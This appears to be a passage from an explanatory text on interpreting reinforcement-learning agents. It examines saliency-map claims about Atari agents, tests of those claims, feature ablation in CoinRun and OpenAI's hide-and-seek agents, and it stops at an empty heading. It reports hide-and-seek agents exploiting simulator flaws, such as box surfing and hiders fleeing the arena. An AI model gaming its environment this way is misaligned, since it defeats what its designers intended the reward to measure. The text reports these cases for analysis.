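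One of the claims concerns Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. Zahavy and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a diver was "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what could show this to be false. If the agent shoots at a diver, one can say that it misunderstood, but it might equally respond differently to divers and enemies and have learned no reason not to shoot divers. The saliency map would look the same in both cases.

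Researchers could make the claim testable by dropping "misunderstood" and stating that the network does not distinguish divers from enemies. They could then swap one for the other at the same position. If the agent steered towards divers and away from enemies, the claim would be false.

The three claims with experimental evidence all described shortcomings of the agent. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent went past without eating it. When they turned the aliens' formation upside down in Space Invaders, their agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, so they ran more games and found that it died mainly from suffocation. Three cases are too few to show that tests usually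 favour the simpler explanation, but they show that such tests were feasible.

### From heatmap to thought

Perturbation and object maps are experiments in which a researcher changes part of an image and measures the effect on the network's output. If the output changes, it depends on that part of that image. Conclusions about tunnels, targets or intentions are harder to justify.

The altered image is usually one that the game could never produce. Breakout never shows a blurred ball, so the network never trained on one, and its response may reveal little about how it handles real situations. Claims about tunnels are about the state of the game, but blurring changes the pixels without changing that state, as Atrey and colleagues point out.

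Blurring also misses patches of uniform colour, because a blurred copy of such a patch is identical to the original and its salience is therefore zero. The map can never highlight the open space through which a ball must travel, however much the agent depends on that space being empty. At a tunnel, blurring changes the image only where the gap meets the bricks.

Even when an agent really does depend on one region, there can be several explanations. The left end of a half-cleared wall contains a gap, but it also indicates how many bricks are left, how long the game has lasted and where the ball has recently been. An agent's value estimate could depend on any of these. In Enduro, Wang and colleagues connected salience at the horizon with the arrival of new cars. Greydanus and colleagues saw an agent focus on the distant mountains, "presumably as a navigation anchor". Yang and colleagues thought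 that their agent recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains, and prepared for the next race. These were different agents, so all three readings may be correct, but the maps alone would not reveal a mistake.

The viewer has to infer why a region is salient. When an Enduro agent had only 13 more cars to overtake, salience moved from the cars to the counter, and Yang and colleagues wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". A more mundane explanation is that the agent earns nothing between reaching its target and the start of the next day, so the counter helps to predict its reward.

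The same team can interpret similar saliency maps very differently. Nikulin and colleagues, whose 2019 claims are also in the survey, trained two versions of an attention network on Breakout. They wrote that one version seemed to see shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy, but speculated that the other "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already".

A map that explains an agent's behaviour should help people predict what the agent will do next. Iyer and colleagues tested this by showing 40 participants clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, each ending just before an important move. Half of the participants then saw ordinary screenshots and half saw object maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suggest that short training may have limited the map group's performance, and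 that the two kinds of picture provided different information because the maps left out the walls of the maze.

The maps did help on one clip. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, as a human player might. Of those who saw the maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would continue down towards a row of dots.

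## Testing saliency explanations by changing the game

A reading of a heatmap can be tested only if it predicts something that might fail to happen. Atrey and colleagues, whose survey had turned up so few tested claims, proposed a sentence that commits a researcher to such a prediction:

X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which results in B.

X is a set of things in the game, such as the bricks. R is the network's representation of a feature of the game, computed from the pixels. B is behaviour over many frames. In the tunnel example, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that region.

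Bricks may be salient to a network that has no representation of tunnels, and a network that does represent tunnels may not use that representation to direct the ball. Atrey and colleagues concentrated on whether the network recognises tunnels. They reasoned that if it does, a tunnel should stay salient when it moves to another part of the wall.

Atrey and colleagues made these changes in ToyBox, a re-implementation of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. An edit in ToyBox changes the state of the game, and the program then draws the screen from that state, so a ball that has been moved still looks sharp, unlike one that has been blurred. An edit can still unintentionally alter something else of interest. They call this a "fat-hand" change, a term from causal modelling, and give the example of moving the player's character to a new position.

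They trained agents with A2C, an algorithm closely related to A3C, on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They then made Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same edited states.

### Moving the tunnel

The Breakout test began with a frame in which a tunnel through the bricks was brightly salient. The researchers first mirrored only the bricks from left to right, then mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. If the salience depended only on the tunnel, it should have followed the tunnel both times. If it depended on how the ball, paddle and tunnel were arranged, it should at least have survived in the complete mirror image. It did not survive even there, which counts against both explanations.

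They also slid the bricks sideways by different distances. The tunnel became less salient as the bricks moved left and more salient as they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle at the far left, and salience still depended on location. They concluded that location was confounded with the formation of the tunnel. In normal play, the region becomes salient soon after a tunnel forms, but this doesn't show that the tunnel causes the salience.

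The prediction assumes that a network with a tunnelling strategy would also apply it when the screen is mirrored. A person sees the mirror image of a Breakout screen as the same problem, but a network has to learn the two sides largely from separate experience. If its games nearly always open up on one side, it may learn about tunnels only there. It would then fail the mirror test despite having a strategy, though a narrower one than "aims at tunnels" suggests. One of the paper's captions allows for this, stating that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

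### A false score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player tries to travel along every passage on the board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, even though the score has no effect on the game. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward. Or, since the game is deterministic, it might have memorised a route and used the score to look up its next move. They tested the claim that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board.

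The researchers falsified the score display in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged the results of 50 runs, each covering the first 1,000 steps of a game.

All four changes to the game affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the salience of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. In the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so one accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the other.

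The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, because the p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats 1,000 time steps as independent observations. The steps aren't independent, since reward barely changes from one to the next. The researchers also set salience to zero and carried the last reward forward whenever an agent died, which could produce some correlation by itself.

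Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience alone doesn't determine behaviour. Someone watching only the heatmaps would indeed have had little warning that the agent was about to play badly. But the maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, since falsifying it changed how the agent played. Steady salience also isn't evidence against the agent having memorised a route. An object map measures how much the output changes when the score is removed, and an agent that looks up its moves by the score would depend on it just as much when the number was wrong.

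The rewards are more informative. If the agent used the score to keep track of its route, the route should break down whether the score freezes, counts down or jumps around. The paper identifies only the two jumping scores as degrading performance, which suggests that sudden changes in the display may have disturbed the network for some other reason. Comparing the routes could test this, but the paper does not report them. In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues suspected that a Breakout agent relied on the score, and suggested training an agent that never sees it.

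### Enemies near and far

The third hypothesis came from watching the saliency maps, where enemies close to the player seemed more salient. One might infer that the agent avoids nearby enemies because it has learned to identify them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of one episode and measured each enemy's salience and distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther away and measured again. If nearer enemies are more salient, salience and distance should be negatively correlated.

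| Enemy | Object maps, normal play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, normal play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | **−0.204** | **−0.126** |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | **−0.191** | 0.132 |
| 3 | **0.119** | −0.022 | **−0.283** | −0.008 |
| 4 | **−0.275** | −0.028 | **−0.320** | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | **−0.217** | 0.032 |

Bold marks correlations with a reported p-value below 0.05. The paper says that salience and distance are not correlated, but in normal play two enemies have significant correlations even in the object maps, and enemy 4's is negative, as the hypothesis predicts. Enemy 2's correlation of −0.298 is probably a misprint, because over 1,000 frames it doesn't fit the reported p-value of 0.35, while −0.030 does. In the perturbation maps, all five correlations are negative and significant. Anyone who thought that nearer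 enemies lit up more may well have noticed a real but weak pattern.

Nearly all of the correlations between enemy distance and salience disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. In normal play, an enemy's distance changes along with much else, such as the part of the board the player has reached, so salience can rise as an enemy approaches without the approach causing it. After the intervention, no correlation in the object maps was significant. In the perturbation maps, only the correlation for enemy 1 remained significant. Enemy 1 was salient most often and so provided the most data. The p-value is 0.01, and with five enemies there is about a 5% chance of at least one p-value that low by luck, so a small effect is still possible.

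The Jacobian maps provide no useful evidence here. For moved enemies, the paper lists a correlation of exactly 0 with a p-value of 0 in every row. A correlation of 0 should have a p-value of 1, so the calculation probably failed.

None of these measurements tests for avoidance, the behaviour in the hypothesis. An agent could dodge every enemy even if the enemies' salience hardly varied with distance. The obvious test is to put an enemy in the player's path and count how often the player turns back.

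### Why unstable salience doesn't refute a strategy

The Breakout test has the same gap, because it measured salience and not where the agent sent the ball. A tunnel's salience can fall sharply even when the agent still usually aims at it. Suppose an agent can aim left or right, and there is a tunnel on the left. The actor gives "left" a score of 4 and "right" a score of 1, and blurring the tunnel lowers "left" to 2. By the perturbation formula, the tunnel's salience is ½ × 2² = 2. In the mirror image, which the agent has seldom seen, the actor gives "right" 2 and "left" 1, and blurring the tunnel lowers "right" to 1.4. The salience is now ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, less than a tenth of its earlier value. Yet the agent aims at the tunnel with a probability of 95% on the first screen and 73% on the second.

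So the experiments weaken the heatmap as evidence for a tunnelling strategy, but they do not show that the agent has no such strategy. Inferring the strategy from the heatmap assumes that the highlighting depends on the tunnel, and in the only agent tested this way, it depended heavily on location. The claim that the agent uses a tunnelling strategy therefore needs other support, such as the test with paired screens described earlier.

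The tests also cover only two games and one learning algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues chose hypotheses about behaviour that seemed atypical, interesting or popular. Their A2C networks could use only the frames in the current input, whereas Greydanus and colleagues' agents also had a memory of earlier frames, so a failed reading of the former doesn't directly refute a reading of the latter. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary, because they were demonstrating a method. Three case studies are too few to estimate how often natural readings of saliency maps fail, though they can prove that they can.

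### Scrambling the network

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) objected instead that people in these case studies had inspected the maps by eye both to form the hypotheses and to check them. They wanted measurements that needed no human judgement. They compared five kinds of perturbation map on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game.

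The first test was a check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers. The researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and makes a new map each time. A map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically. A program that just outlined every object on the screen would produce plausible heatmaps of Breakout but fail this check, because its maps would be the same for any network.

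Most of the methods passed. The most important exception here is the perturbation map of Greydanus and colleagues, which changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's output layer. That layer turns the network's internal activity into scores for particular actions, so a map that hardly depends on it is poor evidence of why the agent chose one action over another.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. It helped to replace the formula, which adds up the squared changes in the scores of all actions, with one based only on the chosen action. They think the original formula registers a general disturbance in the output.

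Blurring a patch changes the activity of the last hidden layer, and the output weights convert this change into changes in the action scores. If the weights are random, the sum of the squared score changes is, on average, proportional to the total squared change in the hidden layer. A patch that greatly changes that layer will therefore tend to look bright on the saliency map whatever the output weights are. If the map instead uses the unsquared change in a single action's score, the result depends on how the change in the hidden layer lines up with that action's weights.

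### Restoring the picture

A map that passes the randomisation check depends on the network, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues checked for this with an insertion test. They hid the whole image, then uncovered it 84 pixels (about 1.2%) at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the advantage the network assigns to its originally chosen action should quickly return to its original level. They also measured how quickly the estimated value returned, and used maps of random numbers as the baseline.

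The results depended on what covered the hidden pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA, a method Puri and colleagues designed to capture what is specific to the chosen action, scored 1.7 on the advantage test with a black cover, compared with 0.06 for random maps. With random noise as the cover, SARFA scored −0.74, below the random maps' −0.22. With noise in Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random maps beat every saliency method tested. Changing how SARFA disturbed the image improved its results with noise but lowered its results with black to about the level of random maps.

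No method did well on all the tests. SARFA was best at identifying pixels that affect the choice of action, while simpler maps were better at identifying pixels that affect the estimated value. Every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the game's score. A high score can indicate how well the game is going without helping the agent decide where to move, so a researcher who sees the score highlighted needs to know whether the map describes the choice of action or the estimated value.

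Evaluations outside games have had the same problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, notes that the results of such tests depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which class's confidence is measured. It also cites Hooker and colleagues, who removed the supposedly important features, retrained the models and found that several methods were barely better than a random ranking.

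### Better maps and a fully known machine

In response, some researchers still use saliency maps but measure them systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation to track what agents respond to during training. According to the paper, this moves saliency maps from a mainly exploratory tool towards "a more systematic instrument". It also reviews a 2021 study in which the saliency maps of PPO agents playing Atari games came to resemble human gaze as the agents improved.

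The early claims rested on a few striking frames. Tracking many maps removes that weakness, but it doesn't show what the salience means. The work of Lapuschkin and colleagues already had this problem with the tunnel's relevance. Resemblance to human gaze doesn't settle the question either, since an agent may depend on the same part of the screen as a person for a different reason.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the correct explanation of a trained network's behavior, so there is nothing to check a saliency map against. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) started from the Atari console itself, whose workings are completely known. They rebuilt it in software so that researchers can calculate gradients through it, and their versions exactly reproduced the memory and screen of a reference emulator in 64 games.

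Maier and colleagues' demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, so a map based on it would suggest that the joystick has no effect on the picture. The gradient is zero because the console stores the cannon's horizontal position as a whole number, which a tiny change in the input doesn't alter. When they replaced this jump between whole numbers with a smooth approximation, the map highlighted exactly the edges of the cannon that move. They have not yet ranked any saliency methods this way or studied a trained agent, but the example shows that a gradient map can leave a region blank even when a known cause is there.

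### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Researchers can also test an interpretation of a saliency map by changing the network instead of the game. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision*, with an agent trained by PPO on CoinRun. In this game, a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

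Their maps show how internal features of the network contribute to its estimated value, which in CoinRun is roughly the chance of reaching the coin. If aᵢ is the activity of one unit in a hidden layer and F(a) is the value that the rest of the network calculates from that layer, the unit's contribution is

aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

The integral adds up the derivative as the layer's activity rises from zero to its actual level. This avoids the problem Jacobian maps have when an output has levelled off. The researchers then grouped units that tended to contribute together and looked at the frames in which each group was most active. One group seemed to detect buzzsaws, another coins, and another enemies moving left.

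These labels were interpretations, much like the label "tunnel" on a bright patch of Breakout. To test them, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a given feature. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
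|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After the buzzsaw edit, only collisions with buzzsaws became more common, by a factor of about 34. This rules out two other explanations. If the edit had simply damaged the network, other failures should have increased as well, and if the feature had detected danger in general, the agent should have run into more enemies. The other edit had a less specific effect, since collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which may account for this.

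In the last row, where buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited agent did with visible ones. The edited agent must therefore have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws, which the map had missed. Repeating the edit never produced more than about 50% blindness to buzzsaws without harming other abilities. The feature was labeled correctly, but it was only part of how the network dealt with buzzsaws.

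The sign of a contribution can mislead too. In some frames, the buzzsaw feature appeared to raise the estimated value at one spot and lower it at the next. The researchers' best guess is that this happens because some things regularly occur together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, and the end always has a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The agent would play the same way in both cases, but in the second the map would make the wall look unfavorable.

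If the coin raises the agent's estimated value, the agent's goal could be the coin, but it could equally be the end of the level, where the coin always is. Agents trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun headed for the end even when the coin was somewhere else.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that they could interpret these features because the levels were so varied. When they trained agents on 100 levels, the agents completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the agents completed 99% of new levels, and the ratings rose to between 70% and 96%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and Hilton and colleagues describe the link between variety and interpretable features as "highly unproven". If they are right, we should expect salience in Breakout to be tied to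 one side of the screen, rather than to reflect a general tunnel detector, because every game starts with the same wall.

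## Hide-and-seek: were the agents using tools?

In 2019, OpenAI published videos of agents playing hide-and-seek. Their surroundings changed from game to game, unlike the wall in Breakout, and their behaviour looked much more human. Hiders barricaded themselves behind boxes, and seekers fetched ramps and climbed in. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, described this as "sophisticated tool use". The agents certainly moved boxes and ramps in ways that won games. Biologists have several definitions of tool use, and whether this behaviour qualifies depends on which one is used. It is a separate question whether the agents understood boxes and ramps, and the best evidence on that comes from tests that Baker and colleagues ran themselves.

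### The game

A team of one to three hiders plays against a team of one to three seekers in a simulated arena. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms in random places. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if the seekers can't see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents receive a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, but no reward for touching an object.

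At each step, the program gives each agent readings from 30 range sensors, along with the positions, velocities and sizes of the objects and other agents in its view. The view is a 135-degree cone in front of the agent, excluding anything behind a wall. Because the agents get this data instead of pixels, they don't have to learn to recognise a box in an image.

The agents also didn't have to learn how to hold an object. An agent can move, turn, and use two yes-or-no actions. "Grab" attaches it to the nearest object in front of it for as long as the action stays on. "Lock" fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. The agents had to learn when to use these actions and where to take the objects.

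The agents learned through self-play, training against opponents that improved at the same rate. A single network controlled both hiders and seekers, and an input indicated each agent's role. The training algorithm was PPO, with a discount factor γ of 0.998. At the start of an episode, a reward in the first scoring step therefore counted for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 0.83, of its full value. With the maze example's discount factor of 0.9, it would have counted for about 0.00004, and training would hardly have reinforced anything the hiders did in the preparation phase.

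During training, the value function also had access to the whole arena, including objects the agent could not see. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent saw, the seekers learned to use ramps, but with the same amount of computation the hiders never learned to defend against ramp use.

### Six phases

Baker and colleagues distinguish six phases of strategy. The episode counts in the table are approximate running totals. The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from the paper.

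| Phase | What the agents learned | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | – |
| Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and get in over the top | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
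| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock the boxes before building their fort | 458 million |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the final strategy, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only way in. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They learned to bring a box to the ramp, climb up, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' fort.

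Surfing is possible because the simulation moves an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. If the agent is standing on a box and grabbing it, the force moves both. A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling on it, because the crate pulls back just as hard. In the simulation, the force comes from outside the agent and the box, so no opposing pull cancels it.

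In a post reproduced by The Sociable, a technology news site, OpenAI wrote that the agents were "using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". The simulation had worked as its code specified, but the code differed from real physics. A person would be unlikely to try surfing, having learned from experience that it doesn't work. The agents had no such experience, so for them it was one more combination of moving and grabbing that might or might not lead to reward. The researchers were surprised because they had not foreseen this effect of their own design. Baker and colleagues themselves list surfing as one way agents exploited "small inaccuracies" in the simulation, along with hiders fleeing the arena behind a shield of boxes.

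### Why each strategy leads to the next

Self-play can produce this order of phases, which looks like two clever opponents responding to each other, without either side working out what the other will do. This can happen because each successful strategy changes which actions earn reward.

Suppose the hiders have learned to build a fort that keeps them out of sight for all 144 scoring steps, so the seekers score −144. In one episode, a seeker happens to push a ramp against the fort, gets over the wall after 60 steps, and keeps the hiders in view for the other 84. The seekers' score is 84 − 60 = +24, which is 168 points better than usual, so training makes the actions that came before the higher score more likely. Before the hiders built forts, moving a ramp would not have helped the seeker, because it would have taken time away from chasing.

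Once seekers use ramps regularly, the hiders' score in these episodes falls from +144 to −24. If a hider then happens to lock a ramp far from the fort, it recovers the lost 168 points. Before the seekers used ramps, locking one away would have earned no extra points.

The hard part is succeeding by accident the first time, because the agents must combine several actions before any of them earns a reward. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with repeated rounds of rock, paper, scissors in which the first player earns a point only by winning every round. With random play, the chance of winning n rounds in a row is 1 in 3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. If training instead starts from the last round, then from the last two, and so on, the number of games needed grows only in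 proportion to n.

Chen and colleagues applied this idea to a simpler version of hide-and-seek by restarting games from selected earlier positions. In some of these, hiders were already close to a box and easily learned to build a fort. All four phases of the simpler game appeared with half the training experience that ordinary self-play needed. We would expect this if agents discover forts and ramps by trial and error, since they learn faster when lucky positions are more frequent. The result doesn't rule out that the trained network also predicts what its opponents will do.

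### A progression that recurs

The six phases were not a chance result. Baker and colleagues trained agents from three seeds and plotted each run separately. They also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, both in the preparation phase and over the whole game. When the hiders began to build forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. The agents moved ramps more after preparation when ramp use began, and the hiders locked more boxes before the seekers were released when surf defence began.

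These measurements are less informative about surfing, which only slightly increased box movement during the main part of the game. The researchers point out that total distance doesn't show which direction an object moved. The averages also don't show the share of games in which a seeker surfed. The hiders responded by locking every box, which is better evidence that surfing was common, because this takes time and would hardly have become a habit if surfing had been rare.

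The evidence for teamwork is weaker. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, which Baker and colleagues interpret as division of labour. But two hiders that paid no attention to each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. A comparison with hiders that can't see their teammates would help separate the two explanations.

Later work has reproduced the early phases, but only in the simpler version, where the hiders can shut themselves in a fixed room by pushing boxes into its one or two doorways. Chen and colleagues found all four phases there, as did *AutoDIME* (2022), which identified ramp use and ramp defence from the ramp's movement and showed the full progression for a single seed. Chen and colleagues' replication isn't fully independent of the original, because Yi Wu worked on both papers.

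The progression also depends on the setting. Baker and colleagues removed sources of variety from the game one by one and counted the phases that still appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
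| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

The walls made the largest difference. With random walls, all six phases appeared even when each team had one agent and the boxes never varied. Without walls, one-agent teams never got beyond the second phase. In two of those three settings, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building forts. A likely reason is that a hider in a corner or a room may need only one or two boxes to complete a shelter, so it's more likely to complete one by accident.

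The amount of experience used in each training update also mattered. In a separate comparison, the standard set-up used 64,000 short sequences per update and reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours. With 16,000 or 8,000 sequences per update, the agents never reached ramp defence.

This limits the claim that simple rules and competition are enough to produce tool use. The arena also has to offer partial solutions that reward an agent before it has mastered the complete one. *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about agents trained with standard reinforcement learning to use T-, L- and I-shaped tools. Their different ways of using the tools were "largely necessitated" by what each shape made possible and by the situation. The hide-and-seek agents still built real forts, and animals also use tools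 only where conditions favour it.

### "Intentionally"

Baker and colleagues went beyond describing what the agents did when they wrote that the hiders "intentionally modify their environment" and that agents change it "to suit their needs". In its announcement, OpenAI reported "progressively more complex tool use" and suggested that this kind of training may one day produce "extremely complex and intelligent behavior". The designers had also given the agents large heads, bright eyes and wide smiles, which encouraged people watching the videos to interpret the behavior this way.

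The press went further. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) called the agents clever in its headline, and Quanta Magazine's headline described them as inventing tools, although every box and ramp was in the arena from the start. Danny Lange of the game company Unity told Quanta Magazine that the systems had worked out "so quickly" how to use tools, and wondered whether they would invent a ladder. The seekers had needed about 100 million games to start using ramps. Benson's article for Inverse, *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, appeared under a line that put the whole process at 4,000 games. The error matters because trial and error would be a much less plausible explanation for an animal that solved such a problem in a few thousand attempts than for an agent that needed a hundred million.

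Some of the researchers were more careful in conversation. Baker told Quanta Magazine that he considered the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". His colleague Igor Mordatch said it wasn't clear that the agents' knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

When we say that a hider barricades a door intentionally, we normally mean that it does so because it expects the barrier to keep seekers out. The rival explanation is a habit shaped by reward, which would produce the same forts. The two explanations predict different behavior when the usual fort would no longer keep seekers out, and two further experiments by Baker and colleagues come close to testing this.

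In one experiment, the researchers added food that hiders could eat only while hidden. The food appeared somewhere in a central square, and each time a hider ate it, more appeared elsewhere in the square. The best strategy was to build a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, hiders learned to do this after 15 billion steps of training. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion. At a quarter, they settled on a small fort and ignored the food. A larger fort takes more time and more boxes, so the hiders may have earned more reward with a small one, and the result doesn't show that they failed to understand what forts were for. It is clearer that the hiders adapted their forts through billions of steps of further trial and error. The experiment did not test whether hiders that already built forts would build a larger one the first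 time they needed it.

In the other experiment, Baker and colleagues put trained agents, without retraining them, into games with four to six hiders, or with three or four ramps. Training had always used at most three hiders and exactly two ramps. The hiders' reward fell only gradually. A rigid routine for exactly two ramps would probably have failed more abruptly, so this is evidence of some flexibility. But part of that flexibility comes from the network's design, which processes every ramp with the same weights and accepts any number of objects.

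### What biologists count as tool use

Baker and colleagues call tool use a hallmark of human and animal intelligence and cite a standard book on animal tools by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck. They don't check their agents' behaviour against the book's definition, which would have counted some of that behaviour as tool use and excluded the rest, in an unexpected way.

Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, trace how biologists' definitions of tool use have changed. In the early definitions, from the 1960s and 1970s, a subject uses one object to affect another. A monkey hanging from a pole by its tail isn't using a tool, because only the monkey and the pole are involved. A bird building a nest isn't using one either, because its beak acts directly on the material. One early definition, by Alcock, requires the tool to change the position or form of a separate object, so it excludes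 a horse that scratches itself with a stick.

The 2011 definition by Shumaker and colleagues is now the usual point of reference. It defines a tool as an external object that the user employs to change the form, position or condition of something else or of the user. The user must hold and directly manipulate the tool during or before use, and must be responsible for orienting it properly. One aim was to exclude cases such as a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Objects joined into a lasting structure that the builder doesn't hold as a whole are classed separately as construction.

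A narrower concept, which Fragaszy and Mangalam call "tooling", requires the user to grasp an object and deliberately use body and object together to act mechanically on a target. Throwing a stone doesn't qualify, because the thrower lets go of it.

Neither definition was written for simulated agents, so applying them takes some judgement:

| Behaviour | Shumaker and colleagues' definition | Tooling |
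|---|---|---|
| Moving a ramp to a wall and climbing it | Tool use, because the agent positions the ramp and then changes its own position | No, because the agent doesn't hold the ramp while using it |
| Building a fort | Construction, like a nest | No |
| Taking ramps away and locking them | No, because the agent acts on the ramp directly | No |
| Surfing on a box | Probably tool use | Doubtful, because the box acts on no target |
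| Carrying a box as a shield | Tool use | No, because the box only blocks the view |
| Pushing a seeker with a long box | Tool use | Probably |

Building a fort isn't tool use by the usual definition, although most accounts present it as the agents' first tool use. Using a movable shield is, and Dani and Ramsey mention a close animal parallel, orangutans that hide behind a branch. Yet Baker and colleagues describe hiders that use shields as having a less sophisticated strategy than those that build forts. They may be right, but that would mean a strategy can be more sophisticated without involving tool use.

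The last row of the table comes from a version of the game in which the seekers collect food and the hiders have to protect it. The researchers had hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the still-immobile seekers into a corner and trapped them there with long boxes. In one variant, they pushed the seekers with a long box. This may be the clearest case of tool use in the paper, and it has received much less attention than surfing.

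The built-in actions complicate the comparison with animals. Shumaker and colleagues excluded lever pressing from tool use because it takes no dexterity or control over an object. The "lock" action resembles pressing a lever, since a single yes-or-no output makes a box immovable. Grabbing also takes a single output, whereas a crow has to learn to hold a twig at a useful angle. The agents still had to carry a ramp to the right place and turn it the right way round, so they met the orientation requirement. But the engineers had supplied much of the skill that makes tool use impressive in an animal.

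Meeting a definition of tool use wouldn't show what the agents understand, either. Biologists have tried to define tool use without reference to the psychology behind it, so knowing that an animal uses tools tells us little about its mind. In a 2011 experiment cited by Dani and Ramsey, Teschke and colleagues gave four problems to woodpecker finches that use tools, woodpecker finches that don't, and a related species that doesn't. The researchers expected the tool users to learn faster because the problems resembled their natural foraging. The tool users did no better on the problems about physical objects, and they excelled at only one general learning task. Other studies do link tool use with higher cognitive abilities, so the finch results don't show that tool use never requires them, but finding out whether a tool user has these abilities requires testing it on something other than its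 tool use.

### Five tests outside the game

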